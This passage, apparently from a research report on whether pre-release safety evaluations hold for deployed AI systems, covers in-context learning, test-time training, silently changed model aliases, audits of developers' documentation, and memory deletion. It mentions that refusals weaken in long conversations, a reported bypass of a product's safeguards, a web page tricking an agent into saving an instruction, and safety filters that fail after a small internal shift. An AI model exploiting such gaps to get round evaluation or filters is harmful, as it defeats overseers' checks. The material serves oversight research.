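Two kinds of change usually disappear when the session ends, whereas memory keeps affecting a system until someone deletes it. The first is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text of the current session while its weights stay fixed. If someone types three product reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review, the model will usually supply the missing label. The second is test-time training, in which the system changes some of its weights while answering and normally discards the changed copy afterwards.

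In-context learning is mathematically closer to test-time training than it might seem, even though only test-time training changes the weights. A rule that only test-time training alters the assessed artifact is easy to apply, but it does not reflect this similarity.

### One gradient step as attention

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which attention layers carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. An attention layer computes a key and a value for each earlier part, and a query for the current part. It scores each key by its dot product with the query, multiplies each value by its key's score, and adds up the results. Before multiplying, standard models convert the scores into positive shares that add up to one, a step called softmax that linear attention leaves out.

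von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear attention layer can do the same calculation as a step of training. Suppose there are N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and a simple model that predicts w · x. Its loss is the average squared error, halved:

loss = (1/2N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If w starts at zero, the gradient is −(1/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ. One training step of size η therefore moves w to (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the trained model's prediction for a new input x is

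prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

If an attention layer's keys are the inputs xᵢ, its values are the answers yᵢ and its query is x, the layer computes Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). The layer's fixed weights can supply the factor η/N, which makes the two results identical.

Suppose an input of 1 has the answer 2, an input of 2 has the answer 4, and the model must predict the answer for 3. In the training step, the gradient at zero is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = −5. A step of size 0.4 moves w from 0 to 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer computes scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the answers by these scores gives a sum of 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6 again. With a step size of 0.1, both methods would give 1.5. The attention layer never stores w, and its own weights do not change.

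Small networks also learn this solution in training. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many such problems, its final weights matched their construction except in scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for linear problems of this kind, the best possible layer performs one gradient step.

### Doubts about real language models

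None of this shows that a commercial chatbot learns from its prompt by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are restricted to small transformers and simple problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue against extending them. The small transformers were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary text. The construction also needs unusually sparse weights. In LLaMA, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the actual share is much lower.

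Their other argument is about the order of the examples. Swapping the two examples above changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Real models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, which Shen and colleagues confirmed by showing LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders. This rules out only the simplest form of gradient descent, since training on one example at a time does depend on order. But they also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they put in its prompt, and the two methods changed its output probabilities in different ways. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which still seems right for gradient descent.

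### Any prompt as a change of weights

A weaker equivalence does hold for real models. After each attention layer, a transformer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Let a be the list of numbers that reaches W when the model sees only the current word, and a′ the list that reaches it when the model also sees the earlier text. Now add this patch to W:

patch = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, so aᵀa equals |a|², and

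(W + patch)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for patching a model's weights so that, without the earlier text, they give the same result as the original weights with it. The patch has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapters.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. These designs also need a small adjustment to a scaling step. The researchers tested the method on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model, without the prompt, wrote the same forecast as the original model with it. The researchers had to compute a new set of patches for every token.

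The result is exact, but it explains little about learning. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn anything from a prompt. They also stress that the hardware never computes the patch during normal use.

Because of this equivalence, whether the weights changed is a poor measure of how far behaviour has moved. For every prompt, some change of weights would have the same effect on the next token, so evaluators can't assume that prompts change behaviour less than weight updates do. Checking whether the weights changed still helps evaluators tell what will last, because a prompt leaves the stored weights as they were and its effect ends when the text is removed.

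### Training on the current input

Test-time training does compute new weights. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it to help image classifiers cope with blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar pictures. The network is first trained both to name the object in a picture and to tell how far software has rotated the picture (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The rotation task needs no human labels because the software sets the angle, so the system can also train on pictures it receives while in use. For each picture, it takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task using rotated copies, then names the object with the updated weights. It discards those weights and returns to the original ones before the next picture.

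Training a network to predict how an image has been rotated can help it identify the object in the image, because the two tasks share the network's early layers. As with catastrophic forgetting, the effect depends on whether the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions.

Sun and colleagues also built an online version, which updates the network once per picture and keeps the update. On video frames with seven kinds of object, a fixed network trained on both tasks was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the version that discards its updates and 45.4% for the online version. The online version gained much more on long runs of pictures with the same severe corruption, where its accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 pictures. The researchers suggest that it does well partly because it can forget the original kind of picture. They suggest this does no harm in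 their setting, but it would matter to an evaluator who had tested the network on the original kind.

### Layers that train while they read

Later designs moved the training inside the network. Some language models keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, called a hidden state, instead of looking back at every word. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) made that summary a small model with its own weights, W. For each new token, the network takes one training step on W, starting from the weights left by the previous token. The loss measures how badly the small model reconstructs one version of the token from another. Every new text starts from the same weights, W₀, which the developer sets in ordinary training.

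Sun and colleagues proved that the simplest such layer gives exactly the same output as linear attention. In that version, the small model is linear, W₀ is zero and every gradient is taken at W₀, as in the two-example calculation above. They also wrote faster software that produces the same outputs without computing most of the intermediate values of W. An auditor checking whether the weights changed after each token could reach different conclusions about the two programs, although a user couldn't tell them apart. Sun and colleagues call W a hidden state and reserve the word "parameter" for weights set by ordinary training.

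In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) gave a model a larger memory of this kind. The memory's weights change most when the text is surprising, as measured by the size of the gradient, and old content gradually fades. Titans can handle texts of more than two million tokens, roughly 1.5 million English words. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because normally no skill carries over once the memory is cleared.

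Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat a model as a set of parts that update at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention layers respond to every token and the weights in its other layers never change after training. Their system, HOPE, adds memory modules that update at several speeds in between, and a component that learns how to modify itself. They also argue that training and testing should not be separate phases. If developers followed that advice, evaluators would no longer have a finished model to assess before release.

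*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying component to images. Unrestricted updates to itself made the component hard to keep stable, so the system controls the size of each update. Evaluators need to test this control as much as the starting weights.

### When the weights go back

These systems differ in when they restore their starting weights, and this timing matters more for an assessment than how they change the weights. In-place TTT, a 2026 method listed in the table, updates a language model's weights for each input.

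| Return to the starting weights | Example | What can influence the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| After each input | The standard image classifier of 2019; In-place TTT | The current input |
| After each text or session | Layers that train while they read | Everything so far in the session |
| Never | The online image classifier of 2019 | Every input since release |

The last row describes what is effectively an online weight update. An operator could move a system into that row by leaving one instruction out of the serving software, without changing the network's design. A server that handles several people at once also has to keep a separate copy of the changing weights for each person, or one person's session will affect another's. The reset rule therefore belongs in the configuration, alongside the starting weights.

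### Conduct within a session

A change that lasts only one session can still do harm during it. Besides the weakening of refusals in long conversations, Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that current language models with fixed weights become less capable when the text gets very long.

The invented work histories in the study by Shao and colleagues are further evidence that text alone can change a model's behaviour. The researchers called them memories, but the models received them as text, and each history worked as a set of examples. A new session without that text would have started with the safe behaviour again.

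Bad examples in a prompt might also affect a model's answers on other subjects, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. If this emergent misalignment arises because the training data suggest a malicious author, a few malicious examples in a prompt could have the same effect for the rest of the session. Evaluators can check this by asking the same test questions after more and more examples.

Test-time updates carry a similar risk. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) found that the safety behaviour of several open-weight models was fragile under these updates.

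### What temporary changes cannot do

If temporary changes could do everything users want, developers would have little reason to take on the trouble of lasting ones. Harrington and colleagues tested whether temporary changes are enough by giving eight methods the same sequences of tasks, mostly with the small model Qwen3-8B. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, adapt only by rewriting instructions or a written playbook. Four retrain the weights, including self-distillation and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The other two are In-place TTT and a method that compresses text into small added components.

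| What changed over time | Rewritten text | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts, in monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones | GRPO learned new facts without a matching loss; self-distillation did more damage than GEPA |
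| Weak signals in company reports, used to predict share prices | Both methods got worse at predicting later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
| Three-step jobs in an email program | A playbook raised one model's success from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised a smaller model's success from 0% to 40.0% |

Written advice improved the email work but did badly where a model had to build up skills over several subjects or find a faint pattern across years of reports. Retraining had limits too, as the method that did best on subjects and reports was among the worst at replacing outdated facts. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. They ran most tests on one small model with its reasoning mode off, and a larger model might make better use of text in its prompt.

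In-place TTT shows most clearly that the reset that returns a system to its assessed state also stops it from accumulating experience. Its accuracy on the company reports averaged 46.9% and never moved away from its starting level, because it lost what it learned from each report before the next. Developers who want a system to improve with use therefore have a reason to remove the reset.

### Which premises survive

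In-context learning doesn't change the configuration, so it doesn't affect identity, constancy or sameness. It makes coverage harder to establish, because the possible sessions vary far more than any set of tests.

Test-time training looks worse for an assessment, but with a reset it can have the same standing. Let W₀ be the starting weights and U the update procedure, including its step size. After reading the session's text x, the system has the weights U(W₀, x), and its behaviour is

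y ~ p(y | x, U(W₀, x), rest of the configuration)

The new weights depend only on x and on what the developer fixed before release. If the evaluators tested W₀ and U together, they tested what users get, and weight changes during a session are part of the assessed system's normal operation. In the conference talk abstract *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. A system that always returns to W₀ still has such a base model, even though its weights change during use.

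This argument fails if the evaluators switched the updates off, perhaps to make their results easier to repeat, because they would then have tested only W₀, and identity would not hold for a product that updates. It also fails without a reset, because the weights would then depend on everything the system had read since release, so constancy would not hold. If each user also had a separate copy, sameness would not hold either.

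Evaluators can check that a reset happened by comparing the weights at the start of one session with those at the start of the next. They also need to know how long sessions last. An agent that works on a project for three months in a single session isn't reset during the project, and by the end its behaviour may depend on far more text than the tests included.

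## Whether the version served is the version evaluated

An AI system can differ from the one described in its safety report even if it learns nothing after deployment. Customers request a model by name, but the company running it decides which model responds and which prompt, filters and hardware are used with it. Any of these can differ from what the evaluators tested, on the day of release or later, while the name stays the same.

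Outsiders could check whether the version served is the version evaluated if they had a chain of custody. In criminal cases, this is the record of everyone who handled a piece of evidence before it reached court. For an AI system, it is a checkable link between the version evaluators tested and the one that answers a customer's request. Regulators need such a link when something goes wrong. The European Commission opened proceedings after reports in December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem.

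### Names that move to another model

Developers move aliases on purpose. In 2025, Anthropic told programmers that it usually pointed its aliases at a new snapshot within a week of releasing it, and recommended using full version names in live products.

The Chinese company DeepSeek began offering its models to programmers under the name deepseek-chat in May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A safety test of deepseek-chat would therefore have described the model being served for about two months on average. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name at deepseek-v4-flash and announced that the name would stop working on 24 July.

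A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that users get that version, either. On 8 October 2026, Google replaced gemini-3.7-flash and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash.

People who use a chatbot app have even less information. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run both a chatbot and an interface for programmers, and none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. That snapshot can differ from the one programmers get. DeepSeek repeated the model's post-training, the stage that produces most refusals, for V4-Flash-0731, but at release it upgraded only the programmers' interface, not its app or website. The app also adds components to the model, such as web search and file input, which DeepSeek first offered to programmers as a full set in November 2026, according to its *Change Log*. A test through the programmers' interface is therefore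 weak evidence about the app.

### The same model in a changed product

A company can change a product's behaviour without changing the model. The Decoder (2025) reported that in May 2025, Grok's account on X began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. VentureBeat quoted xAI's explanation that on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

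According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks on prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring. It had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February.

If xAI's explanation is right, an evaluation of Grok's weights was as accurate on 14 May as on the day before, but gave no warning of what happened. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change. This helps outsiders follow the changes xAI announces, but they can't see whether the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who evades the review could change the prompt in use and leave the published copy as it was.

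A product's filters can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days after their launch in June 2026, the US government placed export controls on both because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both products. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

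When that classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. An evaluator who sent such requests to Fable 5 in July could therefore have scored Opus 4.8. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards, so in this case the evaluation covered the change. Such changes don't break Anthropic's promise to keep the "weights or configuration" of a model ID fixed, because the company counts filters and routing as infrastructure.

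Companies don't always announce such safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the model's launch that Anthropic had retreated from a policy of covertly limiting its use for AI research. Anyone who tested the model's skill at AI research under that policy could have got too low a score without knowing why.

An old filter can also fail when the model behind it changes. Some filters read the vectors inside a model instead of its text, and developers train them on one snapshot of the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted those vectors by about one degree to imitate an update. The filter's chance of ranking a random harmful example above a random harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. After the shift, it made 72% of its errors with high confidence,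 so a monitor that flags uncertain decisions would miss most of them. The shifts were artificial, and a real update might move the vectors less, or in directions that matter less. The result is still a good reason to retest an unchanged filter on every new snapshot.

Hosting companies, which run other developers' models on their own servers, add further differences. A host can save memory by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 120 billion weights needs 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 60 at 4 bits. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the weights have to be rounded. This changes them slightly and can change the model's answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, serves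 the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose.

Hosts also set their own filters and retirement dates. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

### Two audits of public documentation

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much of a chain of custody outsiders can see. They asked 29 questions about each of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They asked four other questions about each host. One rater answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence, which ran to more than 270 entries, supported the scores.

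| What outsiders can find or do | Companies |
|---|---|
| See a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Find documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Look up which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| Learn exactly which snapshot the evaluators tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Match an answer from the service to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
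| Find a content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

AI companies publish many safety results, but they rarely identify the tested version by a name that customers can request. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

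Anthropic was the one partial success. It stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Like results from worst-case fine-tunes, these highest scores are useful for assessing capabilities but not refusals. Even when the evaluated snapshot is named, customers must trust Anthropic that their requests go to it.

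There was only one rater, and another could easily have made the middling counts one or two higher or lower. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers tried to disprove each one by searching documents, archived pages and technical references for a counterexample.

A second audit reached the same conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (ICML 2026) reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. It looked for a safety evaluation that identifies the version tested, a version identifier that customers can see during use, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows the old safety claims. None of the 13 met all three criteria. The two audits probably examined many of the same companies, so their agreement is better evidence that the documents were read correctly than that the finding holds for other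 companies.

Both audits measured what companies publish, so a developer may keep an exact internal record of every snapshot, prompt and filter it has served and still score zero. For this reason, Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. But a private record is little help to a customer or an outside researcher. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle safety-critical language, could record only the names of the models it requested, not a fixed identifier for the models that answered. It therefore couldn't guarantee that anyone repeating the study would reach the same models.

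### Changed answers with unknown causes

Outsiders can also test a service repeatedly and look for changes. The ICML audit included four small probes of this kind. One examined replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, because a test that counts only refusals could misclassify them. Another compared services offering DeepSeek V3, a third compared languages within one service, and the last repeated the same requests for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and time.

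Some of these differences can occur without any change to the system. The same system can refuse a request in English and answer it in another language, which is a problem of coverage. Differences between services or over time are stronger evidence of a change, but they could come from the weights, the prompt, a filter, the numerical precision or the server software. The audit concluded that outsiders can't cleanly attribute them to any one cause.

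In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as investors who read a business pitch and a founder's profile and decided how much to invest. On 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to one dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, using identical prompts. On average, the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. By 2026, an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

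Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but none passed the strictest test individually. This is fair evidence that something changed. The 2025 records don't include the server's own report of which model had answered, so the result doesn't show whether the server was altered or the model was swapped.

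Stronger evidence came from a shorter interval. Between September and October 2026, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite founders rose by about €34,000, nearly doubling, although the model's name stayed the same. This change did pass the strict test. The service also became much faster partway through the October run. The first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so Anthropic may have been serving the model in two different ways. Anthropic advises that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a fixed model ID starts to behave differently, but no document confirms an update in those five weeks.

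OpenAI used to give programmers a more direct clue, a "system fingerprint" attached to some responses that was supposed to identify the server configuration behind the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. The most stable name, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 19% of the responses from any name.

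The codes can still help identify a model. The codes for the alias gpt-4o included 94% of those for its August 2024 snapshot and none of those for the other two dated snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, and many may reflect hardware differences that barely affect the answers, so a new code doesn't show that behaviour has changed. OpenAI is also phasing the codes out, and its newer interface doesn't provide them.

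### Content hashes and attestation

Software engineers solved a similar problem with hashes. A hash function computes a short string of characters from the contents of a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the string, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same string. A hash therefore still identifies the original file even if a company gives the model's name to another one.

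Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can publish the hash with the test results, and a customer can request exactly that version, even years later, if Replicate still offers it. This shows, as Abraham and Bucknall argue, that binding an evaluation to a deployed model is technically feasible. Developers who keep their models' weights secret could do the same, because a hash doesn't reveal the weights. They could also hash the prompt, the filters and the serving software, which would cover the parts of the configuration that changed in the Grok and Fable cases.

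A customer who includes a hash in a request still has to trust the host to run the matching files. Ristea and Mavroudis propose closing this gap with cryptographic attestation. The company would run the model in a sealed area of a processor, which would record the weights and serving configuration at start-up and sign every answer with a key tied to that record. A customer could compare the record with the one in the safety report, and any change to the configuration would show up as a mismatch. The scheme needs suitable hardware and a system for managing the keys, which AI services don't yet have. It also fails if the company controls the whole attestation process.

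Without a company's cooperation, outsiders have to rely on behavioural fingerprinting, in which they send the model the same questions at intervals and compare the answers statistically. Asking more questions makes the result more reliable but never certain. The method also must not mistake ordinary variation between servers for a new model. A company that recognises the questions could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

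The terms of service may forbid such testing anyway. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict it, although only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five ban using their services to develop competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test these services in good faith for research or oversight.

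## Sorting the changes by persistence, scope, controller and reversibility

"Temporary" is too vague a word for sorting these changes, because a change that ends with the session can still last three months if an agent's session runs that long. Persistence, scope, controller and reversibility describe the changes more precisely, and each is relevant mainly to one of the premises that connect a test result to the deployed system.

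Persistence is how long a change lasts. Sessions and releases vary so much in length that it helps to name the event that ends the change, such as the end of a session, the next release or somebody's decision to delete it. Persistence bears on constancy because, if a change ends before the next session begins, that session starts from the configuration the evaluators tested.

Scope is how much of the system a change alters and how many users it reaches. The number of users reached affects whether everyone still has the same system. Retraining can alter every weight and still give everyone the same model, while a saved memory makes one person's system different from all the others by altering a few lines of text. Evaluators can use the amount altered to decide where to begin retesting, but it is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed, since a very small adapter can remove most of a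 model's refusals.

The controller is whoever can cause or stop a change: the developer, a customer, a user, an outside author or the system itself. The party that causes a change may not be the one that can stop it. For example, the owner of a website can change an assistant's answers, but only the assistant's operator can block the site. A developer can test its own change before release, but nobody can do this when a user or a website owner makes the change. The safety assessment then covers the change only if the original tests included something similar.

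A change is reversible if someone can restore the earlier behaviour and show that they have done so. The old assessment applies again only if the restored system is the one the evaluators tested.

"Earlier behaviour" is ambiguous, though. A rollback returns the system to its state before the change and discards everything it has learned since. A removal takes out one item and keeps the rest. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, set an exact standard for removal: the agent must afterwards behave like a twin that had all the same experiences except that one. In symbols,

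distance(p_removed, p_twin) ≤ ε

where the two p's are the agents' probabilities for future outputs and ε is a small tolerance.

| Form of change | Lasts until | Reaches | Who causes or stops it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | The next release | Base weights, for all users | The developer; customers can delay it by requesting the old snapshot | Serve the old snapshot |
| Online weight update | Later updates overwrite it, if they ever do | Base weights or an adapter, usually for all users | Users' behaviour drives it; the developer can stop it | Restore a saved checkpoint |
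| Adapter swap | The next swap | Added weights, often for one customer's users | The customer or operator | Unload the adapter, if it is still separate |
| Retrieval update | Someone edits the index again | The document store, for everyone who uses it | The operator, or outside authors on the open web | Restore the earlier index, or block the web page |
| Persistent memory | Someone deletes it and whatever derives from it | Saved text, for one user or everyone who shares the agent | The user and the system | Restore an earlier copy, or empty the memory |
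| In-context learning | The session ends | No component; one session | The user, and the author of any text the system reads | Start a new session |
| Test-time training | The next reset | Some weights, for one input or session | The system, under the developer's update rule | Reset to the starting weights |

Whether a change affects weights or text doesn't predict the other columns. Test-time training may change weights for only a few seconds, while a saved memory is just text and may last for years.

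### Three published classifications

Afdideh and colleagues classify 48 techniques on six dimensions: what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model's structure the change affects, and what type of model it is. Their treatment of persistence is the most detailed of the three, with eight categories. They distinguish text that disappears after a request from temporary weight changes that software has to undo, since only the weight changes need a test of the reset. They also distinguish scheduled updates from emergency patches.

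The classification's scope dimension covers the model's structure but not how many users a change affects. It would presumably treat both one person's saved memories and a company's document store as lasting changes to the model's input, although only the memories make the system differ between users. The classification also has no dimension for who controls a change. It deliberately leaves out filters, so it has no place for the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5.

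Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into levels by where they keep what they learn: in the current context, in an external store or in their parameters. They separate automatic learning from changes that somebody decides to make, so they exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning. This distinction concerns who controls a change, and the 48-technique classification lacks it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that a store or a set of weights can serve one user or many, but this doesn't affect a system's level.

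Two of the seven forms fit these levels awkwardly. Test-time training with a reset changes parameters, but the changes end with the session, and the parameter level requires changes that last across sessions. Retrieval counts as storage, but systems whose index is updated over time fall between levels.

A third set of distinctions comes from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. The post describes updates as bounded or unbounded, legible or inscrutable, and individual or shared, and treats all three as matters of degree. An unbounded system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Legible updates are ones people can read, which usually means changes to text rather than to weights. When updates are shared, a bad conclusion that one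 copy of an agent reaches can spread to the others.

Neither of the other classifications measures distance from the tested version. Afdideh and colleagues also use "bounded", but for learning that covers a fixed list of tasks, and a model could stay within a short list and still move a long way from its tested behaviour. The three distinctions also have a gap, because they don't record who made a change. A preference that a user saved and an instruction that a malicious web page tricked the agent into saving could both be bounded, legible and individual, even though evaluators would need different tests for them.

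### Deleting text and repairing weights

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguished sharply between the text a system retrieves and what it has learned into its weights. An operator can delete a harmful document that the system retrieves, but removing something harmful it has learned would require selectively altering its weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

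The evidence mostly supports the claim about selective repair. *SoK* (2025), a review of methods for making language models forget, concludes that they tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Models can recover the material after a little more training on related, harmless data. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which aggressive methods also damage other abilities.

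*RePAIR* (2026) is more encouraging, because its method reduced accuracy on the forgotten material to zero while keeping the model useful. But accuracy could also be zero if the knowledge were still in the model and only suppressed, so this result would not overturn the general finding unless attempts to recover the knowledge failed.

However, developers can undo a weight change without finding and correcting the weights responsible. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o by returning to an earlier one. CLaaS keeps everything it learns in an adapter, so unloading the adapter restores the base model.

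The longer a fault stays hidden, the more learning a rollback discards. Suppose a system learns every day and saves a checkpoint every night. It picks up a harmful habit on day 10, and someone notices on day 40. Restoring the checkpoint from day 9 discards 31 days of learning. The developer could recover much of it by retraining from that checkpoint on the same 31 days of data, leaving out the harmful examples. This would be removal by retraining, and it requires both the old checkpoint and the data. The retrained model still wouldn't match the twin exactly, because users' later messages were responses to a model that already had the habit.

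Deleting a document removes its influence only if nothing else has drawn on it. Agents often write new memories from old ones. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. One version of mem0, a memory tool for agents, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that a request to forget must cover everything derived from the original, or it only changes what the system retrieves.

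In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what remains in an agent's memory after a record is deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret, let the memory software write a summary, and then deleted the original record, all without changing the model's weights. A matched agent went through the same steps but never received the secret. One direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second.

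The researchers built that summary by copying the records word for word, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for software that condenses them. But in another test, three models reconstructed a secret without an exact copy in 62% to 99% of cases. The agent's memory contained only the secret's separate parts and a public rule for joining them.

Yao and colleagues studied agents that had already used the information in summaries and plans. Deleting the memory record did not reduce leaks. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work on a single question, but six differently worded probes always recovered the information. When the researchers removed the information from its source, the agent never repeated the exact words, but in 80% of episodes it still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn.

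Their remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the item arrived and replay the rest of the session without it. If the item arrives at step τ of a T-step session, the first τ − 1 steps are the same for the agent and its twin, so only the remaining T − τ + 1 steps need repeating. For an item that arrives at step 90 of 100, that is 11 steps. Yao and colleagues proved that no exact method with the same kinds of saved information can always do this in fewer steps.

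Exact replay requires repeatable outputs and no irreversible effects outside the system. If an agent has already emailed someone's home address to a stranger, replaying the session can't undo the disclosure.

Verifying a removal is harder than verifying a rollback. After a rollback, the operator can compare the hash of the restored weights with the hash of the tested ones. After a removal, there may be no earlier file to match, so someone has to test the system's behaviour. Searching for the deleted words isn't enough, because the agent that still acted on the withdrawn preference would have passed that test. Saleh and colleagues also found that the scoring software missed some leaks because the secret was in a part of the reply it didn't check.

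The Oxford claim is therefore right about selective repair but misleading as a general ranking of text and weights. A developer with a saved checkpoint can undo a weight change more completely than a user can delete a memory that has already shaped ten others. Text still has one advantage, which is that software can easily record which memories came from which. Saleh and colleagues used such records to delete every summary that drew on the secret and rebuild those summaries from what remained. They then recovered none of the secret in the settings where deletion alone had failed. Their records were complete, which may not be true of records in real products.

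### An adapter merged into the base weights

A separate adapter is among the easiest changes to undo. Afdideh and colleagues call a model with such an adapter "fully rollback-able", because the base weights, W, don't change. Once the operator merges the adapter's update, BA, into them, the system has a single set of weights, W + BA. Anyone who kept the adapter might expect to recover W by subtracting BA.

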